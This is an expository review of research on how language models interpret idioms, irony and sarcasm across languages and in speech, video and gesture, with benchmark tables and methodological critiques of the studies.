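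Tamil speakers learn the fixed meaning of this expression much as they learn a word. Speakers also follow cultural rules about who may say what to whom. In Malayalam, another language of southern India, a polite speaker addresses a friend's older sister named Anjana as "Anjana chechi", adding the word for an elder sister. "Anjana" alone would be disrespectful, and "chechi" alone would be too impersonal. Communities can also have their own ways of signalling irony. *The Register Gap* (Achi, 2026) describes Nigerians who switch from Standard English into Pidgin, a creole with its own grammar, to show sarcasm, solidarity or rising emotion.

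The text in front of a model often contains none of this, so the model must have learned it in training.

### Understanding an idiom and using it

People who learn a foreign language often understand an idiom long before they can use it. Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Understanding*, looked for a similar gap in 22 models. They took 325 idioms in Egyptian Arabic, the everyday spoken language of Egypt, from a book published in 1949, and called the collection Kinayat. For the comparison they chose 150 of the more familiar idioms and asked three kinds of question about each, always with two options:

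- **Understanding:** the model sees the idiom and picks the correct explanation over a false one.
- **Use:** the model sees a sentence with a gap and picks the idiom that fits.
- **Understanding in a sentence:** the model picks the explanation after reading a sentence that contains the idiom.

| Accuracy | Use | Understanding | Understanding in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | 64.45% | 78.52% | 89.18% |
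| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.33% | 95.33% | 96.67% |
| GPT-4o | 84.00% | 95.33% | 96.67% |
| ALLaM 7B, an Arabic model | 68.67% | 85.33% | 93.33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.33% | 88.67% | 96.67% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.00% | 48.67% | 62.67% |

The paper reports that average accuracy was 14.07 percentage points lower on use than on understanding, and that adding a sentence raised average accuracy on understanding by 10.66 percentage points. In relative terms, these are a decrease of about 18% and an increase of about 14%.

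The models averaged 78.52% on understanding idioms and 64.45% on using them, but the gap is larger than it looks because blind guessing would score 50%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, these averages mean that the models knew about 57% of the answers on understanding and 29% on use. On that assumption, they could use only about half as many idioms as they could understand. All 22 models did worse on use, although the gap was only 10 to 12 points for the strongest ones.

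The use questions were harder because they require a model to recall meanings, which has little to do with judging what is appropriate. The understanding questions state the correct meaning, so a model only has to recognise it. The use questions offer two idioms without their meanings, so a model has to recall what at least one of them means before it can tell which fits the gap. A native speaker also chose each wrong idiom by hand to be plausible, while GPT-4.1 wrote the false explanations in the understanding questions. The questions don't vary the speaker or the listener, so they can't show whether a model knows that an idiom would suit a friend but not a manager.

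Adding a sentence helps for a similar reason. GPT-4.1 wrote the sentences from each idiom and its explanation, and a native speaker then changed or replaced 77 of the 150. A sentence written to illustrate a meaning usually hints at it, so a model could choose the right explanation without having known the idiom. People learn many idioms from context too, but the 89.18% score reflects that skill as much as knowledge of Egyptian Arabic. Attia and colleagues report no human scores on these questions, so it is unclear how close the best models are to Egyptians.

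Models did much worse at explaining the idioms in their own words than their scores on the two-way choices suggest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best explanations, but they averaged only 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average for all the models was 2.19. Other models gave these ratings, and human ratings on a sample of 220 explanations averaged slightly lower.

Attia and colleagues also tested whether models know the tone of an idiom. Three native speakers labelled each of the 150 idioms as positive, negative or neutral, and they all agreed on 104. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the same label on 89 of those 104 (85.58%). People score 100% only because the researchers removed the 46 idioms on which the three speakers disagreed, and an Egyptian who had not taken part would probably label a few of the 104 differently.

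When models labelled a plain explanation of the idiom instead of the idiom itself, their average accuracy rose by 22 points. So most of the models could tell praise from blame reasonably well when given the idiom's meaning.

### Idioms that are meant literally

Knowing an idiom can also mislead a model, because the same words are sometimes meant literally, as when someone kicks an actual bucket. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of 18 languages and dialects to collect 2,278 idioms. The test uses most of them both figuratively and literally, in single sentences and in short dialogues. Models chose the meaning from four options, and also answered a version without any context, which tests whether they know the idiom at all.

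| Accuracy | GPT-5.2, three languages with much online text | GPT-5.2, 12 languages with little | Gemini 2.5 Pro, three languages with much online text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12 languages with little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom alone | 97.8% | 84.0% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Idiom used figuratively | 97.0% | 86.7% | 98.6% | 94.8% |
| Same words used literally | 35.2% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 52.9% |

The three languages with much online text are Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The 12 with little online text include Javanese, Tamil, Yoruba and the Egyptian, Moroccan and Syrian dialects of Arabic. Both models knew far more of the idioms than they could interpret in context, and they did worst on literal uses in the languages they knew best. Missing knowledge can't explain that. More likely, a model that has firmly memorized an idiom's meaning tends to give that meaning regardless of context, which produces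 false alarms on literal uses.

The wording of the question probably made the problem look worse than it is. The question was what the phrase means, and many people would give the idiomatic meaning even after reading a sentence about a real bucket. Asking what happened in the story would be fairer.

### Translating what an idiom means

A translator has to supply an expression's meaning without a list of options to choose from. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on this in Darija, the Arabic that Moroccans speak every day. The collection has 1,801 sentences and 423 idioms, metaphors and proverbs. For example, someone with "dough in his belly" is evasive or hiding something, and someone "cut from a tree" has no family or social ties.

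GPT-4.1 did best when translating without worked examples. The researchers checked 100 of its translations by hand, accepting 57 and marking 43 as too literal, some of which also had another fault. A Gemini model rated how well each translation kept the meaning on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.13 on bare expressions and 3.82 on sentences, compared with 2.96 and 3.68 for Claude Opus 4.6. The ratings agreed fairly well with those of three native speakers on a sample of 380 (correlation 0.82).

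Some of the literal translations would still make sense in English. In one sentence, GPT-4.1 literally translated an idiom about a man trying to "cover the sun with a sieve" although everybody knows the truth, and most readers could guess that he is trying to hide the obvious. Models also suggested many of the expressions in the collection, which native speakers then checked, so the test may favour expressions that models already know.

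R'baiti and colleagues also had models choose between a literal translation and the intended one. Scores depended considerably on the instructions. The table gives accuracy on the expressions on their own.

| | No worked examples | Six worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.76% | 95.92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.48% | 97.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.68% | 50.36% |

Six examples can't teach a model hundreds of Darija expressions, but they can show it that the researchers want the intended meaning, which the first instructions may have left unclear. They can also teach it to pick the more natural English sentence, since the literal option is usually odd English. A model could do well this way without understanding any Darija. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two best translators but got exactly the same multiple-choice score as three weak models, which suggests that it kept answering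 with the same letter. The translations are therefore better evidence of what the models know.

### Literal readings in four Indian languages

Singh and colleagues tested five models on 578 items that native speakers wrote from scratch in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The items cover implicature, indirect requests, social customs, context-dependent words such as "here" and "tomorrow", and whether a paragraph is coherent. The models were Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 32B, Command A 111B and Sarvam-105B, which has had extra training on Indian languages. Each prompt included three worked examples.

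In one task, models labelled a second statement as following from a text, contradicting it or neither. For example, a teacher tells Rahul that he has "conquered a fort" by passing an exam, a common Hindi exaggeration. A second statement saying that Rahul captured a real fort contradicts what the teacher means. When the correct label was "contradicts", models answered "follows" 53.8% of the time and "contradicts" 23.1% of the time. When the correct label was "follows", they were right 78.8% of the time.

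Singh and colleagues see this as a bias towards the literal reading. A general tendency to answer "follows" would produce much the same figures, so the results fit either explanation. Some of the labels may also be debatable, since a strict reader could say that a remark about an exam neither supports nor contradicts a claim about a fort.

Their multiple-choice results are stronger evidence for a literal bias. On items where one wrong option was clearly the literal reading, the models chose that option in 59.1% of their mistakes, compared with 33.3% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the writers designed the literal options to be tempting and the other wrong options may have been easier to dismiss.

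#### Mistakes that culture doesn't explain

The mistakes have different causes. In one example, a Punjabi speaker says, "Once my daughter is married, I will bathe in the Ganga", to express relief at having carried out a great parental duty. All the models interpreted this as a plan to travel. Missing cultural knowledge is a good explanation, since a reader from elsewhere might well make the same mistake.

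Missing cultural knowledge is a poor explanation for some errors. In one Punjabi item, someone arrives late and an aunt says, "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program." All five models interpreted this as a warm welcome, yet an English speaker would recognise the sarcasm at once from the translation. In a Malayalam item, a father exclaims that he can't even breathe in this house. The models interpreted this as trouble breathing, though the figurative meaning is also clear in translation.

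The models may have read the Punjabi and Malayalam badly. Singh and colleagues wrote the items in Latin letters, as many people in South Asia do when typing messages. When they repeated the multiple-choice questions in each language's own script, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5%. Qwen3 gained 23 points in Malayalam, and Command A gained nearly 18 in Tamil, although Qwen3 did slightly worse in Punjabi. Giving the models the same items in English would help to show whether their problem was the language or the culture. It was the language if they then noticed the aunt's sarcasm.

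### Local signals of irony

The Nigerian phrase "You don try well well" praises someone's effort. It is sincere when said to a student at graduation, but scathing when said to a mechanic who has returned a car still faulty for the third time. Achi uses these examples to argue that models fail on Nigerian speech because they miss the context, and that a switch into Pidgin is itself a marker of sarcasm.

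The evidence for that last claim is weak. Achi, who works in public relations and designed the test for a commercial media-monitoring product, wrote the 30 items that three models answered and decided the correct labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the variety of English in a third of the items without guidance and in 73% when given a long description of Nigerian usage. Achi expects mistakes about the variety to cause mistakes about the meaning.

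Achi's own figures suggest otherwise for irony. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged whether an item was ironic in 28 of 29 cases without the guidance and 27 of 29 with it. So it could recognise irony even when it couldn't tell Pidgin from Nigerian English, probably because each item came with a full description of the situation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower overall than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with 30 items the differences may well be chance.

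None of this tests whether the switch to Pidgin itself signals sarcasm. To test that, researchers would need pairs of remarks that mean the same thing in the same slightly ambiguous situation, one entirely in Standard English and the other ending in Pidgin. If Nigerians found the second more sarcastic and a model didn't, the model would be missing a local signal.

*BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compares sarcasm and sentiment in Australian, Indian and British English. Most benchmarks use Standard American English, so they can overstate how well models handle other varieties. According to the dataset's documentation, models do worse on Indian English because it contains more dialect features and more mixing with other languages.

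This comparison uses text from real communities, so it is realistic but hard to interpret. Indian and Australian writers differ in vocabulary, topics and perhaps style of sarcasm, and any of these could lower a score. *Trans-EnV* isolates the effect of wording by automatically rewriting six standard tests into 38 varieties of English. Accuracy on the rewritten tests fell by up to 46.3%. Because the questions are otherwise the same, the cause must be the wording or errors introduced by the rewriting. But these are general tests, so they can't show whether a dialect makes sarcasm in particular harder to recognise.

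### Why scores fall outside English

Researchers often blame low scores on missing cultural knowledge, but the cause could also be a lack of training text, faults in translated test items or questionable labels.

**Thin training data**

Attia and colleagues tested how many proverbs models had memorised by removing the last word of each and asking the models to supply it. The models completed 75.43% of 394 English proverbs but only 10.65% of 198 Arabic ones. But when choosing between two explanations, they were right about 91% of the English proverbs and 87% of the Arabic ones. A model can therefore often interpret a saying that it can't recite, as people can with an unfamiliar proverb. Accuracy on Egyptian idioms was only 76%, perhaps because idioms are shorter and offer fewer clues.

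Training on more text in a language probably helps, and in Cao and colleagues' study the models from Chinese companies did better in Chinese than in English. But Sarvam-105B, which had extra training on Indian languages, answered 77% of Singh and colleagues' multiple-choice questions correctly, while Gemma 4, a much smaller general model, answered 86%.

A translated test may contain little of the culture it is supposed to represent. *Small Wins Big*, a study of sarcasm in Hinglish, uses a test of 2,344 headlines, half from the American satirical site The Onion and half from HuffPost. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them into a mixture of Hindi and English. Two annotators checked a sample of the study's translations and found 15% unsatisfactory. Understanding one headline, about George W. Bush being elected president of Iraq, requires knowledge of American politics but not of India.

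DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned model, got 83.9% of the Hinglish headlines right, beating four larger models. The best of those, Llama 3.1, got 62.3% after seeing worked examples. DistilBERT was trained on 18,760 English headlines and then on 2,342 Hinglish ones. Without the Hinglish training, it got only 56.9%.

However, the labels depend on which website the text came from, so the test measures how well a model can tell The Onion from HuffPost. DistilBERT had thousands of examples of each site's style and of Gemini's Hinglish, while the larger models had almost none. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn a narrow task with few resources, but we can infer little from it about whether that model would understand sarcasm from an Indian teenager.

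One advantage of translation is that it provides the same item in two languages. Before seeing any examples, the four larger models got between 61% and 69% of the English headlines right and between 50% and 60% of the Hinglish ones. The jokes were the same, so the loss of 7 to 17 points comes from the mixed language and the faulty translations. But the English scores were already poor, so much of the models' difficulty was unrelated to Hindi.

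Translating prompts into English can also make models less accurate on cultural tasks. In *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of practical tasks that depend on local culture, models got 36.40% of the answers right when researchers translated the prompts into English, 8.08% lower than with the original languages. Earlier research had found that English prompts usually help. *CulturALL* suggests that translation removes some of the cultural context. If so, researchers who translate everything into English may mistake this lost context for a gap in the model's knowledge.

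Idioms are especially hard to translate. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) matched 18,785 pairs of idioms by meaning across nine languages. On average, language models judged 68.5% of the matches to be full equivalents, and 92.3% to be at least partial ones. Pairs of distant languages, such as German and Japanese, had fewer full equivalents. Replacing an idiom in a test with one from another language therefore often changes its meaning slightly, while explaining it in plain words removes the difficulty.

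Native speakers wrote Singh and colleagues' items, which avoids translation problems, but each language had only one writer. The whole team reviewed every item, though a Tamil speaker may not be able to check a subtle point of Punjabi manners. The error analysis of the statement-labelling task covers four of the five models. About a quarter of the items were missed by all four, rising to 42% for social customs. Singh and colleagues conclude that these items expose a real weakness in the models. Some may, but items that every model fails are also the ones most worth checking for wrong labels.

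One native speaker's labels can't represent a whole community. The three Egyptians in Attia and colleagues' study disagreed about the tone of nearly a third of the idioms. Labels from outsiders are worse, because an outsider may miss the same signals as the model and mark its mistake as correct.

A planned study would avoid several of these problems. *Pragmatic Interpretation of Irony in Moroccan Darija* proposes comparing 40 to 60 native speakers with GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, but it has no results yet. The researchers will take 40 to 50 ironic remarks from everyday talk and social media or write them in the same style. A separate panel of 10 to 15 Moroccans will rate how natural and culturally familiar each remark is, and the researchers will keep only remarks for which at least 80% of the panel agree on the type of irony. Each remark will have one version with a full description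 of the situation and another with only a brief hint.

The study predicts that models will fall furthest behind people on new ironic remarks that depend on local culture, and that they will lose more accuracy than people when the description is short. People and models will explain the remarks in their own words, so they can't guess from a list of options, and raters will judge the explanations without knowing which came from a model. Familiarity ratings for each remark will help show whether models struggle with Moroccan culture or with irony in general. The plan includes some sincere remarks so that participants don't call everything ironic, but it leaves them out of the main analysis. The analysis should include them, because several models in earlier experiments found irony where there was none.

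## Tone of voice, facial expression and gesture

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who rolls her eyes and says sarcastically, in a flat voice, "Oh, that's just great." A transcript keeps the positive words but loses her pitch, her pauses, the stress on "great" and the eye roll. If it also leaves out what went wrong, a reader can't tell whether she was sarcastic. Multimodal models, which take in sound and video as well as text, could in principle use these missing cues.

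That evidence is hard to interpret, because sarcasm has no fixed tone of voice. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, report that slower speech is one of the most consistent signs of sarcasm across languages, but studies of English disagree on whether sarcastic speakers raise or lower their pitch. In the two comedy collections they measured, sarcastic lines in English were louder, lower in pitch and somewhat longer than sincere ones. In Mandarin, the sarcastic lines had more pausing and more rises and falls in pitch.

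In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (Li, Nayak and Coler, 2026), a synthetic voice read 24 neutral sentences in eight ways, combining fast or slow, loud or soft, and lively or flat delivery. Sixty-six listeners rated the loud versions about 0.3 points more sarcastic on a five-point scale, and speed had no reliable effect on their ratings. Qwen3-Omni, a multimodal model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead rated the slow versions more sarcastic. But individual listeners hardly agreed with one another (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so tone without context is weak evidence of sarcasm even for people.

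### Scores with sound and pictures

Researchers mostly use two collections to test spoken sarcasm. MUStARD++, an extension of MUStARD, has 1,202 clips from English-language sitcoms, and MCSD has 2,705 clips of Chinese stand-up comedy. About half the clips in each are sarcastic. *SarcasmReasoner* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared zero-shot models with classifiers trained on each collection.

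| System | Macro-F1, MUStARD++ | Macro-F1, MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal, zero-shot | 50.13 | 57.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7 billion parameters), zero-shot | 54.64 | 52.20 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, zero-shot | 57.55 | 59.31 |
| Qwen3-Omni (30 billion), zero-shot with reasoning | 63.13 | 64.53 |
| Trained network that combines text, sound and video | 67.74 | 73.68 |
| Support vector machine, an older type of classifier | 70.14 | 73.66 |
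| SarcasmReasoner | 72.13 | 77.09 |

Random guessing would score about 50. The trained classifiers beat every zero-shot model. Similarly, a program trained on word pairs beat GPT-4 on Reddit comments.

SarcasmReasoner is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Omni. First, Qwen3-Omni generated eight explanations for each training clip, covering the words, the voice and the picture. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni was then trained on the explanations that reached the right label. A final stage of training on the clips rewarded it for correct answers and for describing evidence that was in the clip. A separate model checked the evidence, because multimodal models sometimes justify an answer with a mocking tone or an eye roll that isn't there.

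The training added 17 points in English and 25 in Chinese. SarcasmReasoner beat the support vector machine by only two points in English, or about four of the 181 test clips. Fine-tuning the same model on labels alone also did well in the study by Li, Gao and colleagues, scoring 70.1 in English and 80.3 in Chinese, so the explanations may have added little accuracy. The reward for real evidence did improve the model's explanations of the picture. Human judges preferred these 55% of the time in English, against 14% for a version trained without that reward, but they often saw no difference in the explanations of the words or the voice.

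Small differences in these scores mean little. Li, Gao and colleagues measured 62.2 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni on MUStARD++, almost eight points above the figure in the table, possibly because they used different instructions. The labels are also uncertain. *What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026) notes that chance-corrected agreement among the people who labelled the original MUStARD was only 0.23 in one phase and 0.59 in another.

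None of the models in the table is among the strongest of late 2026. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test of spoken requests for help, including some that a listener has to infer from a voice or a face. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest of 30 model configurations, with 59.6 out of 100. It recognised the request 74% of the time but met the speaker's needs only 43% of the time. The test doesn't cover sarcasm, so it is only indirect evidence that the newest models still have trouble with speech.

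Pipal and colleagues also gave six open models the same MUStARD clips in different forms. Some models did best with a transcript, others with video or with a description of the clip that the model itself had written. Across this and two other collections, giving a model both text and video rarely beat the better of the two alone. But text and video led to different mistakes, and always taking the right answer when either input produced it would have raised macro-F1 by about 0.07. So sound and pictures contain information that the transcript lacks, but the models can't pick the right input for each example.

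Video alone was of little use to Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored 51.0 on both collections. Li, Gao and colleagues attribute this to supplying the video as a few still frames, which can easily miss an eye roll. The images did contain useful information, because adding them to the audio raised a trained classifier's score on MUStARD++ from 66.8 to 71.2.

### Wording against delivery

When a model does better with audio, it is hard to tell why, because a recording contains the words as well as the voice. *CLASH* separates the two by altering each clip in several ways. One version flattens the pitch and evens out the loudness but leaves the words clear. In Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words, this version only halves the pitch movement. Another version keeps the pitch movement but makes the words hard to understand, and a third both flattens the voice and obscures the words. All versions keep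 the original timing.

The table shows how well Qwen3-Omni separated sarcastic from sincere lines. Each figure is the probability that a random sarcastic line got a higher sarcasm score than a random sincere one, so guessing would give 0.5. The Chinese lines come from television conversations and the English ones from MUStARD.

| | Original | Wording kept | Delivery kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
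| Chinese, line alone | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.549 | 0.471 |
| Chinese, with earlier dialogue | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.682 | 0.673 |
| English, line alone | 0.775 | 0.669 | 0.370 | 0.343 |
| English, with earlier dialogue | 0.780 | 0.682 | 0.499 | 0.486 |

The wording helped the model much more than the delivery did. The English figures below 0.5 are partly due to clip length, because sarcastic lines averaged 5.8 seconds and sincere ones 4.5, and the model gave longer unintelligible clips lower scores. After the researchers balanced the clips for length, the advantage of wording over delivery was 0.135 in English and 0.148 in Chinese.

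The voice affected the model's sarcasm scores. When the words were unintelligible, keeping the pitch movement raised the score for 75% of the Chinese lines and 83% of the English ones. But the scores of sincere lines rose almost as much, and the model still classified every line as "not sarcastic".

Delivery seems to have helped more when the model could also understand the words. The original English recordings beat a neutral synthetic reading of the same lines by 0.088, even though the synthetic words were clearer. Some of this gain may come from the studio audience's laughter, which Chen and colleagues removed from such clips before testing. *CLASH* describes no such step. In Chinese, the original recordings beat versions with flattened delivery by 0.046, but this advantage almost disappeared when the researchers compared lines from the same conversation.

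Earlier dialogue helped most when the recording contained little information. Without wording or delivery, the Chinese score was still 0.673, which must come almost entirely from the dialogue. When the researchers withheld the dialogue, delivery affected the model's scores more strongly but did not consistently make up for the missing context.

### Mistaking expressive speech for sarcasm

Chen and colleagues looked for vocal features that mislead models. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni with a transcript, a recording or both. They also used a recording filtered to keep only frequencies below 300 hertz, which preserves melody and rhythm but makes the words unrecognisable.

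Qwen3-Omni called more clips sarcastic when it had the recording as well as the transcript. In English, missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 percentage points as a share of all clips, while false alarms rose by 9.8 points. In Chinese, missed sarcasm fell by 9.7 points and false alarms rose by 8.6. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that audio raised false alarms without improving the detection of sarcasm. The filtered recording had a similar effect when the model also had the transcript. Given only the filtered recording, the model called almost nothing sarcastic.

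Many false alarms arise when the model compares plain words with an expressive voice. In one case, its reasoning described a "high-pitched, drawn-out tone" that contradicted the words. Models seemed to follow a similar clash rule in the opera stories, but there the words clashed with the situation instead of the voice.

The sincere clips that the models mistook for sarcastic had higher pitch and more irregular pauses than other sincere clips. Neither feature is a good sign of sarcasm in these collections, and in English the sarcastic lines had lower pitch. To test whether these features caused the mistakes, the researchers raised the pitch of correctly judged sincere clips by 8.8% and lengthened some of the pauses, by about half in English. The models then called 34% to 61% of the English clips and 19% to 41% of the Chinese ones sarcastic. Making the opposite changes to the misjudged clips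 corrected 30% to 56% of them.

This is good evidence that pitch and pauses affect the models' answers, but the percentages may overstate how much. The researchers altered only clips that the models had got right, so any change could only add mistakes. Altering an unrelated feature by a similar amount would show how many answers change anyway. The researchers checked that the altered speech remained clear, but they report no ratings of whether people found it sarcastic. They cite earlier work in which English listeners rated speech with longer duration and altered pitch as more sarcastic, so people might also mistake some of the altered clips for sarcasm.

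The same changes affected Gemini 3 Flash Preview much less, flipping its labels on 5% to 17% of clips. They were designed around the Qwen models' mistakes, so other changes may mislead Gemini more. Adding recordings to transcripts still raised its false alarm rate in English by 13 percentage points. *CHARM* (2026) reports that zero-shot models at every level of capability label too much as sarcastic.

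### When more of the scene helps or harms

For *MuSaG*, Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) collected 214 statements from German satirical television and asked people to judge whether they were sarcastic from the transcript, the sound, the silent video, or sound and video together. On the 155 statements whose labels were unanimous, people scored an F1 of 87.9 from sound, 86.1 from text and 68.6 from silent video. The best model on text, Qwen3-8B, scored 87.8, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.8 from sound.

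Scott and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on the voice and that models fail to use it. They base the first claim on a difference of less than two points between sound and text, or about three statements. In the second, they give too little weight to Gemini's improvement from 84.4 with the transcript alone to 92.1 with the recording as well, which means it must have used something in the sound. Some of Gemini's trouble with sound alone may come from mishearing German. Pipal and colleagues found that six open models, not including Gemini, made far more transcription errors in German news clips than in English sitcoms.

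The researchers then gave the best model for each input up to 15 seconds of what came before the statement. Three examples show how the results varied:

- **Context helped.** "That is exactly how you win people's hearts" looks sincere alone, and all four setups (text, sound, video, and sound with video) got it wrong. The added exchange was about not having read an election manifesto and reciting lines from memory, and all four then recognised the sarcasm.
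- **Context harmed.** A presenter explains that all parliamentary groups can now propose changes to a bill. The statement is sincere, and all four setups got it right. Just before it, the presenter says mockingly that the matter sounds settled, and with that included, three of the four called the explanation sarcastic.
- **Context made no difference.** A presenter asks whether the politician Lars Klingbeil really called digital infrastructure a German strength, and whether he has ever been to Germany. All four setups recognised the sarcasm with or without the earlier speech.

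Overall, the harm was much greater. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83.3 to 45.6 on the transcripts, and Gemini's fell from 74.9 to 52.2 on sound with video, where random guessing scores about 52. Scott and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't identify which part of the longer clip to judge, and the second example fits that explanation.

But the prompt quoted the statement, so a distracted model should have kept some of its earlier accuracy. Mismatched statements, contexts or labels would also produce scores near chance, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Extra context doesn't always lower scores, since earlier dialogue improved Qwen3-Omni's results in *CLASH*.

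### Gestures described in words

A model can miss the meaning of a gesture because it didn't see the gesture or didn't understand it. Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, removed the first problem by putting the gesture into text. In their dialogues, the only reply is silence, a face emoji or a described movement. For example, a person who is told to write ten pages of a report every day points to a broken laptop. The model chooses from five interpretations, including that the person can't do it because the laptop is broken.

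| Accuracy | Indirect reply in words | Reply without words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94% | 76% |
| OpenAI o3 | 96% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 46% |

The 15 models averaged 67% accuracy on movements, 51% on facial expressions and 45% on silence. A movement often includes a clue, such as a broken laptop, while silence after a request for help with moving house means "no" only because of how people usually refuse.

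In more than half of the mistakes the researchers analysed, the model chose a vague description, such as that one person asks a question and the other responds only with an action. These descriptions are true but leave out what the person meant. The instructions asked for the underlying intention, so these answers were wrong, but they may reflect caution more than ignorance. Larger models improved when given worked examples, which suggests that they had already learned what many of the gestures meant. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and only six students provided the human scores.

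### Information or a new shortcut

Sound may help a model separate sarcastic remarks from sincere ones, or it may only make the model more likely to label both "sarcastic". Li, Gao and colleagues' counts for the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni on 406 Chinese clips clearly show the second pattern. In the table, d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds apart, and a more negative c means it labels remarks "sarcastic" more readily.

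| | Sarcastic clips recognised | Sincere clips called sarcastic | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 61% | 44% | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Transcript and recording | 80% | 64% | 0.47 | −0.59 |

Sound added almost no new information. On the English clips, it corrected 24 mistakes and introduced 13, so it seems to have added some information along with the same bias, but the overall change was not statistically reliable in either language. The recordings may have misled the model more in Chinese because stand-up comedians tend to use an animated voice for both sincere and sarcastic lines.

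Training on labelled clips can teach a model which features matter, but what it learns may not apply to other languages or settings. When Li, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni only on English explanations, it scored 59.7 on the Chinese clips, compared with 69.8 after Chinese training. *ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses only sound and compares moments of an utterance with its overall emotional tone. Its F1 was 75.3 on MUStARD++ but only 62.9 on spontaneous podcast speech. A system trained on television may partly learn how actors perform sarcasm.

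A pause or a high voice is informative mainly when it differs from how that person usually talks. A model that treats either one as a sign of sarcasm on its own would probably misjudge people who always speak that way, such as a nervous caller or someone searching for words in a second language.

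## What prompting, training and added context change

When Qwen2.5-Omni received a recording along with the transcript, it called more Chinese clips sarcastic but got hardly any better at telling sarcastic clips from sincere ones. Prompts, extra context and further training can likewise raise a score without making a model much better at this distinction. Judging a gain requires knowing what the model scored without help, what the test contains and how many mistakes the model had left to correct.

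### Asking the model to reason

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. This helps with arithmetic, where each step depends on the one before. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether it suits sarcasm in *Is Sarcasm Detection a Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* A reader may notice an exaggeration, an odd hashtag or a clash with the facts in any order. Their framework, SarcasmCue, has four methods:

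- **Chain of contradiction:** the model works out what the words say, then what the speaker probably intends, and checks whether the two conflict.
- **Graph of cues:** the model collects several cues, such as wording and emotion, and links them without following a fixed order.
- **Bagging of cues:** the model answers several times from different selections of cues, and the majority decides.
- **Tensor of cues:** the method combines numerical representations of the cues.

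*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026) summarises the original results. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 did best with the chain and the graph, the tensor helped smaller models most, and the framework beat earlier methods on four datasets.

Two other teams have since tested the first three methods on different models. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o on two sets of debate posts, a set of tweets, and television lines from MUStARD. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini on the debate posts and tweets. The columns cover different test items, so results can be compared only within a column.

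| Average macro-F1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 55.7 | not tested |
| Chain of contradiction | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| Graph of cues | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Bagging of cues | 68.1 | 72.2 |

The chain of contradiction raised GPT-4o's score by three points, mostly because its score on the tweets rose from 63.2 to 70.6. It lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by almost two points, and that model also did worse on the tweets. Ordinary chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4o's score by 12 points, but Schmitt and colleagues report that it improved irony detection by up to 46% in Gemini 1.5 Flash on tweets from the same competition, while worked examples worked better for GPT-4o-mini. These results support Yao and colleagues' doubt about step-by-step reasoning, but they also show that the alternatives Yao and colleagues propose don't reliably help a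 newer model.

In pragmatic metacognitive prompting, the model analyses what the speaker implies, assumes and intends, then reviews that analysis before answering. The review can correct a hasty reading, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from both the post and the model's knowledge. A model that misunderstood the speaker may also repeat its mistake in the review.

#### Asking about the speaker's mind

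Cao and colleagues compared step-by-step instructions with theory-of-mind questions, such as what the speaker really thinks, wants or intends beyond the literal meaning. In both conditions, the model first wrote down its reasoning without answering, then saw the item again with its notes. The table gives average accuracy over all eleven tasks, in English and then in Chinese.

| | Plain instruction | Chain-of-thought | Theory of mind |
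|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.0 / 41.9 | 57.9 / 47.2 | 57.3 / 49.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.8 / 54.3 | 67.4 / 57.5 | 70.6 / 60.8 |
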